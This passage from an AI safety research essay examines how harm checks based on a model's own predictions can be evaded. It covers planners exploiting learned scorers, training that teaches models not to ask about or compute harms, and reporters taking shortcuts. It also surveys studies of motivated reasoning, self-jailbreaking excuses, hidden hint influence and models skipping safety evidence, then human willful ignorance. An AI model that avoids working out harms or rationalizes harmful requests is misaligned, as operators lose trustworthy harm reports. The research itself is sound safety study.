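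The paper also proves a limit on how badly the model can misrank two policies. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, the model's probability for any next event is off by at most 0.01, and the planner looks no more than about 11 steps ahead. Then the model can't score one policy more than 1 unit above another that is actually better by more than 1 unit. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends this guarantee to only about 101 steps.

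The theorem shows that misranked policies exist, but not that a search will find them or that they do much harm. It also concerns only what the reward measures. If the reward is the factory's cost over one year, a predictor could rank all schemes perfectly without predicting anything about the wells.

### Language models as simulators

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, tested language models as predictors in Diplomacy, a board game where seven players write orders in secret and carry them out at the same time. An agent with a fixed strategy played ten phases from each of 500 starting boards. It succeeded if it finished with at least as many supply centers (the territories players compete for) as it had at the start.

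The agent played each game inside a language model, which predicted the resulting boards. The researchers then replayed the agent's orders in a real game engine, with opponents who responded to the true board. When the agent played directly in the engine, it succeeded 65% of the time.

| Model | Other players' orders hidden: imagined success | Same orders in the engine | Other players' orders given: imagined success | Same orders in the engine |
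|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 82.8% | 41.2% | 55.8% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 82.8% | 42.2% | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 61.0% | 38.0% | 18.2% | 34.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 83.6% | 39.8% | 41.0% | 41.4% |

Every model's forecasts were far too optimistic when it had to predict the opponents' orders. Giving the models those orders removed most of the optimism. GPT-6-Luna's forecasts even became pessimistic, because the games it simulated often became invalid before the end and were counted as failures.

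These predictors forecast boards that never came about, so their predictions were wrong rather than missing. The agent also followed the same strategy inside and outside the model, so the gap comes from ordinary prediction error, not selection.

In another test, Ni and colleagues had the agent draft several sets of orders and used a fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B model to pick the set with the best predicted board. When the opponents' orders were hidden, the predicted gain kept growing as the number of drafts rose to 32 but the actual gain did not, which is another example of the optimizer's curse. When the opponents' orders were given, using the model to pick from ten drafts worked almost as well as using the engine.

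### A robot arm that stops short of the handle

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) studied search against a learned score. In one task, a simulated robot arm must open a drawer. At each step, the planner draws 256 candidate action sequences, all variations on what a policy copied from demonstrations would do. A scorer trained on human comparisons of video clips rates the candidates, and the planner carries out the first action of their weighted average. The candidates all get similar weights under "gentle" search, while nearly all the weight goes to the top scorers under "hard" search.

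The planner used the true simulator, so any failure came from the scorer. One of the researchers had compared 300 pairs of clips to train the scorer, which was 97% accurate on held-out comparisons. The copied policy on its own opened the drawer in all 10 runs, with an average return of 898. Gentle search opened it in all 20 runs, but hard search opened it in none of 20, and the return fell to 216. In recorded runs, the arm pulled about 10 centimeters short of the handle.

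The labeller had marked 55 of the 300 pairs as too close to call. When Bakshi and Bose ranked every pair by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they kept only the pairs the labeller had decided, hard search never opened it, even with those pairs in the right order. Because the scorer lacked information about close pairs, it was wrong about exactly the plans that hard search compares.

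Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal this. Another scorer for the drawer, trained on 500 computer-generated comparisons, was 88% accurate on test data, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with true return among the planner's own candidates. Measuring a harm check's coverage on a random sample of drafts could be misleading in the same way.

Bakshi and Bose also work out the worst case, in which the scorer's error falls mostly on the plan that the planner picks. If the planner picks the highest-scoring of N candidates, that plan can be overrated by √(N − 1) times the standard deviation of the errors, which is a factor of about 16 for 256 candidates. But if the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 256 is only about 3 standard deviations above average, so errors with one-fifth the spread of the scores could cancel the entire gain.

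Real searches often do better than this. When the arm had to open a window, harder search improved the return from 295 to between 375 and 392, however many labels the scorer had. In another drawer experiment, the search took the highest-scoring of N noisy actions. With a scorer trained on 500 comparisons, choosing from 16 actions gave a return of 530, worse than the 755 from taking a single noisy action. With 2,000 comparisons, choosing helped at every N tested.

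### Imagined successes on robots

Predictors that generate video of a robot's future can make large errors of the same type. *PiL-World* (2026) compared success rates in generated video with those of real robots on three tasks. An earlier model, Ctrl-World, was off by an average of 63.2 percentage points, and the paper's own model by 12.0. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that baseline models tended to show a completed task after the robot had failed to grasp the object, which inflated predicted success most for weak policies.

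A small omission can make a forecast wrong. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) examined three families of video models on 26 Atari games and found that errors in predicted return were concentrated at moments when a player scores or the game ends. A model can draw a whole sequence well and still misjudge its value because it misses one contact between ball and paddle.

*WoVR* (2026) warns that a policy trained inside such a model can learn to produce imagined successes instead of real progress. *HaWMPO* (2026) tested this kind of training with the predictor frozen. The original robot policy succeeded on about 49% of simulated tasks. Training with an existing method raised this to about 57%, and a method that accounted for the model's prediction errors raised it to 63.7%. Training against an imperfect predictor therefore still helped, though some of the possible improvement was lost.

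Other researchers looked for exploitation and found little. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), predicted and actual returns were close on a task where a two-part pendulum has to swing upright. The paper suggests this was because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at each step, which left little room for errors to build up.

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners on the same learned models. All of them overestimated their returns, by 2.05 to 2.19 units when planning 10 steps ahead and 2.41 to 2.56 when planning 30. The paper found no evidence that its stronger optimizer exploited the model more than random sampling did. The overestimate came mostly from how the researchers trained the model to value future states.

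### Hazards that nobody asked about

When a predictor never works out a plan's harms, its predicted score still agrees with the actual score, so evidence of the problem requires an independent record of harms. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) provides such a record for kitchen work. Six language models wrote step-by-step plans for 100 recipes, and a program tracked 262 kinds of objects through each plan. The program distinguished immediate failures (such as chopping without a knife), which stop the plan, from latent failures, which don't. In one latent failure, the cook can complete every step, but the salad is unsafe because its vegetables were cut on an unwashed board used for raw chicken.

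GPT-5.4 wrote plans with latent failures for 56% of the recipes. The figure fell to 14% when the researchers had it review each plan against a checklist, and to 17% when they had it predict the effects of each step before writing it. The model could therefore work out many of these hazards, so they resemble uncomputed harms more than underivable ones. This is an inference from the plans, however. The model may have represented some hazards internally and left them out, and the researchers had no reporter to detect this.

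Asking GPT-5.4 only to keep track of the kitchen's state cut immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but left latent failures at about 1.1. Asking it to check for safety problems cut latent failures to 0.55. The checklist in that review explicitly named food safety and appliance safety, so the model was told which kinds of problems to look for. The same review helped weaker models much less. For Llama 3.3 70B, it reduced the share of plans with latent failures only from 52% to 46%.

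Lu and colleagues also tried a method called ReAct, where the model sees the result of each step and corrects its plan. Immediate failures fell to 0.06 per plan, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The feedback contained no information about latent hazards, and the steps added while replanning created more chances for those hazards to occur. Correcting a plan with a check that catches only some failures can therefore increase the failures it misses, even without a search that favors them.

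Researchers could use the same kitchen to test for selection directly. A model would draft many plans for each recipe, and researchers would reject the plans in which the model predicted a hazard and keep the shortest of the rest. Washing the cutting board adds steps, so the shortest plans would tend to skip it. Researchers would count latent failures with 1, 10 and 100 drafts, with and without the rejection step, to measure how much the search favors hazards that the model could have predicted but did not.

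## When training changes what the model works out

In the searches described so far, the predictor stayed fixed and only the plans changed. Developers may also train these systems with the harm check as part of the reward, and that training can change coverage too.

Suppose the planner loses λ points of reward each time the predictor works out that a plan would hurt somebody. If h is the share of harmful plans and c is coverage, as before, the average penalty per plan is λhc. For example, when h is 10%, c is 90% and λ is 10 points, the average penalty is 0.9 points.

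Training can halve this penalty by halving either h, so that the planner proposes half as many harmful plans, or c, so that the predictor works out half as many of the harms. Either change reduces the penalty by 0.45 points and cuts the share of plans that the check rejects from 9% to 4.5%, so operators can't tell from the rejection rate which one happened. But 0.5% of the plans that pass are harmful if h has halved, compared with 5.8% if c has halved.

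### Which is easier to lower

At the factory, the unlined pond was $115,000 cheaper than the cautious design. If the penalty for a computed harm is worth $200,000, the planner gains from proposing the pond whenever the predictor would work out its harm less than 57.5% of the time. A $1 million penalty lowers that threshold to 11.5%, but it also increases the planner's gain from any drop in the predictor's coverage.

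Even if causing harm gives a plan no advantage, the outcome depends on where training starts. In a simple model, h is the chance that a plan is harmful, c is the chance that the predictor works out the harm, and gradient descent can change the log odds of each equally easily. If h starts at 10% and c at 90%, the log odds of h at first fall nine times as fast as those of c, and by the time h reaches 1%, c has fallen only to 87%. If c instead starts at 50%, it falls to 16% by the time h reaches 1%. A fall in either one weakens the training pressure to lower the other, because lowering c reduces the loss very little when few plans are harmful, and lowering h reduces it very little when the predictor misses most harms.

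Prediction loss also helps keep coverage up, but only for harms that affect the forecast, such as the coughing workers. No similar pressure preserves the calculation about the wells, so coverage would tend to fall first for harms that appear outside the forecast.

Foresight also helps the planner, which earns more if it can anticipate spills and fines. But agents may need less accurate foresight than expected. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) studied training that teaches agents to predict their next observation. Replacing the true observations with mismatched ones from the same environments lowered prediction accuracy by 15.3% to 61.6%, but the agents still did substantially better on their tasks than the untrained model. The trained agents considered more possible actions and got stuck in loops less often, so part of the benefit came from something other than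 accurate prediction.

### Plans that are hard to analyze

A planner can lower its penalty without any change to the predictor by proposing plans that take a lot of computation to analyze. This only requires that the planner's reward include the penalty. In reinforcement learning, the planner samples plans, and training makes the ones that score above average more likely.

In the earlier example, the predictor worked out 99% of simple harms and 50% of convoluted ones. With a penalty of 10 points, a simple harmful plan loses 9.9 points on average and a convoluted one loses 5. If the harm saves money worth 7 points, the simple plan scores 2.9 points below a safe plan and the convoluted one scores 2 points above it, so training makes the convoluted plan more common. If the savings are worth only 3 points, both harmful plans score below the safe one, and training favors the safe plan. The penalty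 never gives the planner a reason to complicate a harmless plan.

Since the predictor analyzes any given plan as well as before, its coverage of an old set of test plans stays the same. Operators would have to measure coverage on the planner's new plans to see that it has fallen.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a related problem. An agent whose reward depends on a model's beliefs may be able to game the reward by entering belief states that the reward function misinterprets. An honest reporter would interpret the predictor's state correctly, but it can't report a harm that the predictor never worked out.

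### Inference that stops early

The predictor's own inference changes only if the penalty affects the predictor's parameters. This can happen when the planner and predictor share a network and the penalty's gradient flows into it. That requires a differentiable signal, such as a probability of harm that the reporter reads from the predictor's state. The penalty can also affect the parameters without gradients, if developers train several predictors and keep the one whose planner earns the most reward.

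A gradient could lower the reported probability by cutting the calculation short, or by moving its result to a part of the network that the reporter doesn't read. If the result moves, the predictor still computes the harm, but the reporter no longer translates the predictor's state correctly.

Christiano and colleagues analyze a similar incentive for the reporter, a penalty on computation time. They hope it would favor the direct translator over the human simulator, because the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out.

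In a refined version, the reporter chooses which of the predictor's results to read, and the computation that produced those results counts toward the reporter's total. Suppose a robber takes the diamond and leaves a fake screen that later rips. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but the human simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the screen will rip on camera.

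This advantage disappears if the reporter can take shortcuts. To save computation, it helps to look for an argument that settles the question early and to stop once further computation would improve the answer too little to be worthwhile. Ideally, the reporter would call the diamond safe only after finding an argument that it really is. But it can stop sooner if it also accepts an argument that people will believe the diamond is safe. With the robber who rigs the camera first, the reporter can therefore call the diamond safe as soon as the camera is rigged, before any computation has determined whether the robber steals it. Training can produce this reporter if the shortcut ever saves time on the training data.

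Here the reporter is the part that stops early. If the predictor still finishes its forecast and works out the theft, the harm is computed but never reported. If the whole system stops when the reporter has its answer, the theft is never computed.

A time penalty and a penalty for computed harms would both shorten a predictor's inference, but at different points. A time penalty makes the predictor stop wherever further calculation isn't worth the time, whether the pond is over sand or clay. A penalty for computed harms makes stopping most valuable where the predictor is likely to find a harm. If that penalty is 10 points and the next step has a 30% chance of revealing poisoned wells, taking the step loses 3 points on average, whereas over thick clay it loses none because there is no such harm to find.

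The predictor could stop over sand but continue over clay only if it had some internal sign that sand is riskier, and an honest reporter could read that sign. But the predictor could also learn to stop in both cases, because training doesn't reward it for confirming that the clay is safe. It might then have no such sign for the reporter to read.

Developers can prevent this by keeping the penalty out of the predictor's training. For example, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes never rewarding or selecting a predictor for the consequences of its predictions.

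### Questions that never come up

Some systems have no separate predictor. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers and can use this text both to plan and to forecast. Whether it works out a harm may depend on whether it writes a question such as "Where will the solvent go?"

A reward might favor low cost and subtract a penalty whenever the model submits a plan after working out that the plan does harm. If the model asks about the solvent and adds a liner, the pond costs $375,000. If it asks, discovers the harm and leaves out the liner, the pond costs $285,000 but the model receives the penalty. If it never asks, the pond costs $285,000 and there is no penalty. Not asking scores highest, so training makes the model ask less often.

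Without a penalty, an unlined pond would earn the same reward whether or not the model computed its harms. A penalty on computed harms lowers the reward only when the model computes them, so training favors not computing them. If developers instead penalized actual harm, measured for example in a detailed simulation, computing the harms and adding the liner would score highest as long as the penalty exceeded the liner's $90,000 cost.

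This route needs only ordinary reinforcement learning on the whole chain of thought, with no gradient through a separate predictor. However, training can only strengthen behavior that it samples, so the samples must include some chains that contain the question and some that don't.

A penalty for thinking can have a similar effect. *Einstein World Models* (2026) describes reasoning models that call a separate world model to run visual thought experiments, and it suggests an optional penalty for each call. With that penalty, a call increases the total reward only if it raises the reward for the final answer by more than the penalty. A call that reveals only a leak after the forecast year would therefore lower the total reward.

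Rewards can also encourage a model to consider harm. For harmful requests, *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the reasoning a higher reward the earlier the chain of thought shows awareness of the harm, and zero if it never does.

### What experiments show about motivated reasoning

None of the following experiments penalized a model for working out a harm, so they test the three routes only indirectly. They do show several ways a model can end up acting harmfully even though it has the knowledge to do otherwise.

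Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, in five settings. They rewarded it for complying with harmful requests in one setting, and for preferring one type of option, such as an immediate payoff over a larger later one, in the other four. The training sets had 230 to 238 examples. For each example, the model wrote 16 answers with a chain of thought, and training used the best and worst. The reward usually reached its maximum within ten rounds.

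The researchers then gave the trained models a "constitution", a list of principles that contradicted the training. In the harmful-request setting, the principles were to consider the user's intent, the risks and how to reduce them. With more training, models followed the constitution less and engaged in more motivated reasoning, arguing toward a conclusion fixed in advance. One model concluded that writing a racist essay would help society because it would anger people and lead them to combat racism.

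A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning on a scale from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers also rated 50 examples, and the two scores matched exactly in 27 and were within one point in 46. Howe and Carroll also used the original Llama model as a monitor. As training went on, it more often caught a violation when it saw only the final answer but approved the same answer when it also saw the reasoning. The reasoning misled Gemini in only 0 to 2 of about 60 cases. The researchers ran each experiment once, so it is unclear how much the results vary between runs.

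In the harmful-request setting, the constitution had already raised the question of harm, and the models seem to have considered the harm and then reasoned away their concern about it. Howe and Carroll point out that a chain of thought can accurately record biased reasoning. This matters for the computed-conclusions guarantee, because if a model concludes that a harmful plan is fine, an honest reporter will repeat that conclusion. Howe and Carroll also cite Baker and others (2025), who found that penalizing the content of a chain of thought can teach a model to hide its reasoning instead of giving up the behavior.

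Training that has nothing to do with harm can also lead models to explain away the harm in a request. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested models that other developers had trained to reason about mathematics, science or code. These reasoning versions gave harmful answers to 60% to 95% of 313 harmful requests, compared with fewer than 5% for the original models. In 20% to 60% of these cases, the chain of thought contained an excuse, for example that someone asking how to steal credit card data might be testing a store's security.

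The models had usually worked out the harm. In more than 85% of the cases with an excuse, the chain of thought also correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked directly whether the requests were safe, the models were right 95% to 99% of the time. In one chain they followed sentence by sentence, an internal measure of perceived harmfulness fell after the excuses, and restoring it during the chain could bring back refusals. An honest reporter might therefore answer differently depending on when someone asks.

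In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for motivated reasoning inside three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's suggestion, and counted an answer as motivated if the hint had changed it. They kept only the cases where the chain of thought didn't mention the hint. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, on the models' internal activations.

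Before the model had written a word, the probes could partly predict which answers would be motivated. Given a motivated case and another case, they ranked the motivated one higher 65% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the model had finished its chain, the probes did better than a language model that read the whole chain. In these experiments, the model computed the hint's influence but didn't state it, so an honest reporter could in principle reveal it. Timing matters here too, because on one set of questions a probe for the hinted answer was 99% accurate at the start of the chain, close to chance in the middle and 95% accurate near the end. The study used hints instead of harms and did no reinforcement learning.

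*Lie to Me* (2026) reports a similar result from earlier work that did use reinforcement learning. As training made models rely more on hints, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

Other results leave it unclear whether the model worked out the harm. In *MortalMATH* (2026), reasoning models kept solving a mathematics problem while the user described an emergency. The paper offers the hypothesis that training on mathematics rarely rewards a model for stopping. The models may have recognized the danger and carried on, or never considered it. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that such models have enough safety knowledge but fail to activate it while reasoning, which is closer to never working out the harm. The survey also cites a finding that shorter reasoning could make models' answers less harmful, so more reasoning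 does not always help.

### Models that choose whether to look

The closest evidence about harms that a model never considers comes from *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026). Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide whether to deploy a system, for example in healthcare or fraud detection. They could inspect safety evidence first, though this sometimes carried a penalty. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure lost 150, and halting earned nothing. When a report was directly available, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96.3% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72.3%, GPT-5.5 in 68.4% and o3 in 48.3%.

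The models mostly explained their choices in terms of expected value, but the stated probability of a problem had little effect on what they chose. If every problem would cause a failure and the model would halt after finding one, inspecting is worth 15 points when the probability is 10% and 105 points when it is 70%. Raising the probability from 10% to 70% increased the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points.

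Tafveez then used 50 scenarios to separate the cost of looking from the consequences of having the information. All four models looked every time when looking was free and created no obligations.

| Model | Looking costs 60 points | Looking is free, but a problem must be fixed and may cancel the project | Looking is free, and a problem must be fixed but can't cancel the project |
|---|---|---|---|
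| GPT-5.5 | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| o3 | 18% | 40% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 90% | 96% |

The possibility of cancellation most resembles a penalty on computed harms, because finding a problem puts the reward at risk. Only o3 reacted strongly to it, while all four models looked less when they lost points for looking. This suggests that penalizing computation may reduce coverage at least as much as penalizing what the computation reveals. But Tafveez chose some of the scenarios because models had often skipped the evidence in them, so the percentages do not describe the models' general behavior.

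When a model didn't open the file containing the evidence, it never learned whether there was a problem. But without the file, it couldn't have worked out the answer by thinking longer. The experiment also tested models that had already been trained, so it can't show whether training against a penalty would have made them check the evidence less often.

### How to tell the outcomes apart

A direct experiment would need a record of actual harm that doesn't depend on the model. Researchers could build a factory simulator that tracks groundwater for ten years, then train copies of one reasoning model under different rewards. One copy would be rewarded only for low cost. A second would also be penalized for each harm that a probe detects in its internal state, and a third would instead be penalized for each harm that occurs in the simulator. After training, the researchers would train new probes,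 since training may have changed where the model represents the information that the old probe detected.

They would test each model on its own new plans and on a fixed set of harmful plans from before training. The table shows the results they would expect.

| What training changed | Harmful plans among the new ones | New probe on the fixed set | Chain of thought on the fixed set | Direct question about the wells, with time to think |
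|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model avoids the harm | Fewer | Finds the harm | Mentions the harm | Correct answer |
| The model computes the harm but doesn't state it | No fewer | Finds the harm | Doesn't mention it | Correct answer or a denial |
| The model doesn't compute the harm | No fewer | Finds nothing | Doesn't mention it | Correct answer |
| The model can no longer derive the harm | No fewer | Finds nothing | Doesn't mention it | Wrong answer |

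These effects could occur together. A planner that had learned to propose hard-to-analyze plans would show normal results on the fixed set but low coverage of its new plans. Researchers could confirm this by having the original model analyze the new plans. If its coverage of them is also low, the plans have changed.

The probe needs its own control. A powerful probe could read the soil type, slope and distance from the model's activations and calculate the danger to the wells itself, even if the model hadn't. To check for this, researchers could run the same probe on a model that they know doesn't do this calculation. They could also alter the internal feature that the probe reads and see whether the model's answers change.

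Coverage can fall even if training hasn't taught the model to avoid finding harms. If training removed every plan with a simple harm from the earlier example of 10,000 drafts, coverage would fall from 74.5% to 50%, but missed harms would also fall, from 255 to 250. So researchers should check whether missed harms, h(1 − c), have become more common overall.

### Whether training finds what the reward misses

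All three routes rely on the idea that training selects a policy that exploits whatever the reward misses. Some critics reply that this claim about how models learn may be false.

Their argument starts from how the algorithms work. Proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning method, samples the model's behavior and makes a step more likely if what followed went better than expected. When reward arrives only at the end, most of the signal for individual steps comes from a learned estimate of future reward. The algorithm strengthens the computations behind successful samples, but it does not compare every possible policy to find the one with the highest reward. A model might therefore learn early on to foresee harms and avoid them, and keep doing so even though not foreseeing them would earn more reward.

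Some of the evidence supports this caution. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* found that even random rewards improved agents on a set of web tasks. When agents had 64 attempts at each task, the share of tasks with at least one success was 14.3% higher than for the untrained model. Yong and Bach found models making excuses for harmful requests after training that never rewarded such excuses, and they found none of the excuses' common phrases in one model's training data. In both cases, the content of the reward was a poor guide to what the model learned. A model could also stop considering harms without being rewarded for it, so these findings don't make the harm check safer.

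However, the three routes can operate even if training doesn't find the best possible policy. At the factory, the learned estimate of future reward would fall as soon as the model generated the question of where the solvent goes, because that question usually leads to a more expensive pond or a penalty. Training would then make the question less likely at that step. The algorithm would only need samples with and without the question, and the model wouldn't need a goal of staying ignorant.

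The claim is strongest when a system explicitly searches for the highest-scoring plan, or when developers keep whichever trained version earns the most reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it depends on how often the model already checks for delayed harms. A model that nearly always checks will rarely produce unchecked plans during training. But GPT-5.4 often left hidden hazards in its plans in Lu and colleagues' kitchen tests, so a model like that would readily produce them.

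## How people avoid knowing, and how far the comparison holds

A manager who expects bad news from a soil test may decide not to order one. Training can make a model less likely to work out where the solvent goes, apparently for the same reason, which is that the answer tends to be expensive. Economists, psychologists and courts have studied such behavior in people for decades, and some of their findings carry over to models.

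### Why anyone would refuse free information

In standard decision theory, nobody should turn down free information. Someone who looks at the evidence can still do whatever they would have done without it, or switch if the evidence favors another option. Looking is therefore never worse on average, and it is better if there is any chance that the evidence will change the choice. The mathematician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967, but Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds the idea earlier, in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

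The proof has conditions, and *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* argues that the conclusion is false without them. Looking must use no resources, and it must not change how well the options turn out. A rule that punishes only knowing harm breaks the second condition, because a harmful plan turns out worse for a chooser who has looked.

Suppose a plan earns its chooser 10 units but has a 20% chance of being harmful. The harm would do 50 units of damage, which the chooser must cover only if they caused it knowingly. A safe plan earns 4. A chooser who first finds out whether the risky plan is harmful will keep it 80% of the time and otherwise switch to the safe one, for an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. A chooser who doesn't find out gets 10. Ignorance is therefore worth 1.2 units to the chooser, which is the 20% chance of harm times the 6 units lost by switching.

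Raising the penalty for knowingly causing harm from 50 to 500 would change nothing, because an informed chooser already drops the harmful plan and never incurs the penalty. Penalizing every unexamined plan by its expected harm, 0.2 × 50 = 10, would make finding out the best choice. Finding out would still yield 8.8, while the safe plan would yield 4 and going ahead without checking would yield 0.

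A much smaller charge would be enough to make finding out the best choice. The charge for each unknowing harm only has to exceed 6, the amount the chooser gives up by switching plans. At 7 per harm, going ahead without finding out yields 8.6 on average. If finding out itself lowers the chooser's payoff by 1, the charge must exceed 11.

### People who leave the button alone

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, let people find out the consequences of their choices for free in a dictator game, where one person decides how much money two people get. In the baseline treatment, option A paid the decider $6 and the recipient $1, while option B paid each of them $5. Spiekermann (2013) reports in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* that 74% of deciders chose the equal split.

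In the hidden-information treatment, A still paid the decider $6 and B still paid $5, but there was a 50% chance that the recipient's payments were the other way round, in which case A was better for both people. Deciders could click a button to find out for free. Of the deciders, 44% didn't click, and 86% of those chose A. Among those who clicked and learned that A would leave the recipient with $1, only 25% chose it.

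If 74% of people give up a dollar when they know it will help, only about 26% should have no reason to find out whether it will, yet 44% chose not to find out. Dana and colleagues conclude that many people in the baseline treatment behaved fairly mainly because they disliked appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Spiekermann, drawing on his work with Weiss, mentions the possibility that some people sincerely believe fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are certain it will help. These people would not be looking for an excuse.

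The basic result has held up well. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people and found that 40% avoided the information. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than in treatments where everyone saw the consequences. Vu, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, gives this as a fall from 55% to 39%. The rate of ignorance varies widely. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) found rates from 16% to 73% in 14 studies, with 45% overall. According to Big Think, most participants in the meta-analysis were European or American, and they made one-off decisions in a laboratory.

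### How much of it is deliberate

People who don't click a button to see the consequences may want an excuse, or they may not be paying attention. Vu and colleagues found that people who chose to see the consequences were 7 points more altruistic than people who saw them automatically. If all the ignorance came from distraction or confusion, the two groups should have behaved alike, so some of it was probably deliberate, though this comparison doesn't measure how much.

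In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2021) tried to measure how much of the avoidance comes from concern about looking selfish. Their control condition kept the game the same but gave the decider's payment to a third person. A decider with no money at stake has no selfish choice to excuse, and can look and then do whatever seems fair. In four studies with 4,626 people, most of the avoidance remained in this condition, and concern about looking selfish explained at most 19% to 34% of it. The rest could have come from laziness, inattention, confusion, fear of bad news, or reluctance to weigh one person's gain against another's. The published version (2023), with 6,421 people, also found that image concerns matter less than one might expect.

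tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, had the same people make several kinds of choice over about ten days. In each one, some of the payments were hidden until the decider asked to see them. For comparison, each person also made the choice with everything visible.

| What people chose between | Left the information hidden | Change in choices when it could stay hidden |
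|---|---|---|
| More money for themselves or more for a charity | 22.5% | 12.1 points |
| A fair or an efficient split between two charities | 20.4% | 12.5 points |
| Two splits between charities, one plainly better | 13.5% | 5.7 points |

The option to stay ignorant changed people's choices about as much when only charities' money was at stake as when their own was. Even when people had nothing to gain and no hard trade-off to avoid, more of them chose the worse split if they could stay ignorant.

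tho Pesch and colleagues then looked at who had stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake. People who ignored information only in that situation made 41% of these choices, a pattern that fits self-serving avoidance. Another 33% came from people who ignored information every time, which looks like inattention, and 19% from people who ignored it whenever there was a trade-off. But many of those who ignored information only when their own money was at stake also chose selfishly when they could see everything, so the information may simply not have mattered to them. Without them, the self-serving share falls to 21%. The researchers inferred these motives from patterns of choice and did not measure them directly.

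They also object to treating selfish choices as evidence of selfish motives. Someone who hasn't clicked sees only that A pays them $6 and B pays them $5, so they will almost certainly choose A, whatever their reason for not clicking. The factory's planner chose the unlined pond in much the same way, by comparing the costs available to it.

Small changes to the setup greatly affect how often people remain ignorant. Grossman and Hua describe an experiment in which ignorance fell sharply when people had to choose actively whether to look, and fell further when they were shown the information unless they declined it. In other studies, time pressure increased ignorance and cheaper information reduced it. But when ignorance no longer excused a selfish choice, people readily looked even if the default was not to. This suggests that a default influences people more when they have a reason to accept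 it.

Orquin, Pittarello and colleagues describe a case between avoidance and distraction in *Willful inattention*. People may pay less attention than usual to relevant information because they want to avoid it, even when it is in plain view. An experiment that records only whether someone clicked would miss this.

### Blame for not finding out

In 2018, the public learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained Facebook users' data. Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that Facebook should have known, and Senator Richard Blumenthal called Facebook's ignorance "in effect willful blindness." *A framework for blaming willful ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025) uses this case to introduce research on how people judge such ignorance. People generally blame the willfully ignorant more than those who couldn't have known, but less than those who knew.

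Kirfel and colleagues propose three inferences that may explain this. Observers may infer that someone who avoided the facts already suspected them, or that the person would have acted the same way if informed. They may also infer something about the person's character, such as little concern for others.

Some experiments support the second inference. When a fictional chief executive deliberately stayed ignorant about a product's harm, participants thought it more likely that the executive would have launched the product even knowing about the harm. Deliberate ignorance had less effect on blame when participants were told what the executive would have done. Kovacevic, Bonalumi and Heintz (2024) found that people blamed the willfully ignorant less when the information was hard to get. That difficulty is an innocent reason for not looking, so observers can infer less about what the person would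 have done if informed.

But people sometimes avoid information that would have made a difference. In the numerical example above, the chooser stays ignorant because finding harm would make them drop the plan. Someone who would go ahead anyway also gains from ignorance, because they avoid the penalty for knowing. Under a harm check, the information would also have made a difference, because the operators would have rejected the plan.

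People blame the willfully ignorant less than those who know, so ignorance keeps some value as an excuse, but that may not make it worthwhile. In the example, finding out is still the better choice if the penalty for unknowing harm is above 6, even when it is far below the penalty of 50 for knowing harm.

### When firms do better by not testing

A duty to disclose what one knows can also discourage people from finding out. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) analyzes a seller who can test a product when buyers can't see whether the test took place. Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2 to buyers, and a test costs the seller 1.

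If sellers may keep their results secret, buyers have reason to distrust products with no published result. Suppose buyers paid the average value, 6, for these products. Sellers would then test, publish the good results and hide the bad ones. Soon only bad products would lack a published result, and their price would fall to 2. A seller who never tests would also get only 2, while one who tests would get 6 on average, or 5 after paying for the test. So sellers test, and buyers can tell good products from bad.

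Now suppose the law requires sellers to publish every test result they have, and they obey. Buyers then know that a silent seller didn't test, so they will pay 6. A seller who tested would get 10 or 2, which also averages 6, but would have to pay 1 for the test. Sellers therefore don't test, and buyers know less than they did without the disclosure rule.

Operators with an honest reporter are in a similar position to these buyers. When the reporter reports no harm, they can be sure that the predictor hasn't worked one out, but they can't tell whether the predictor ever checked for harm.

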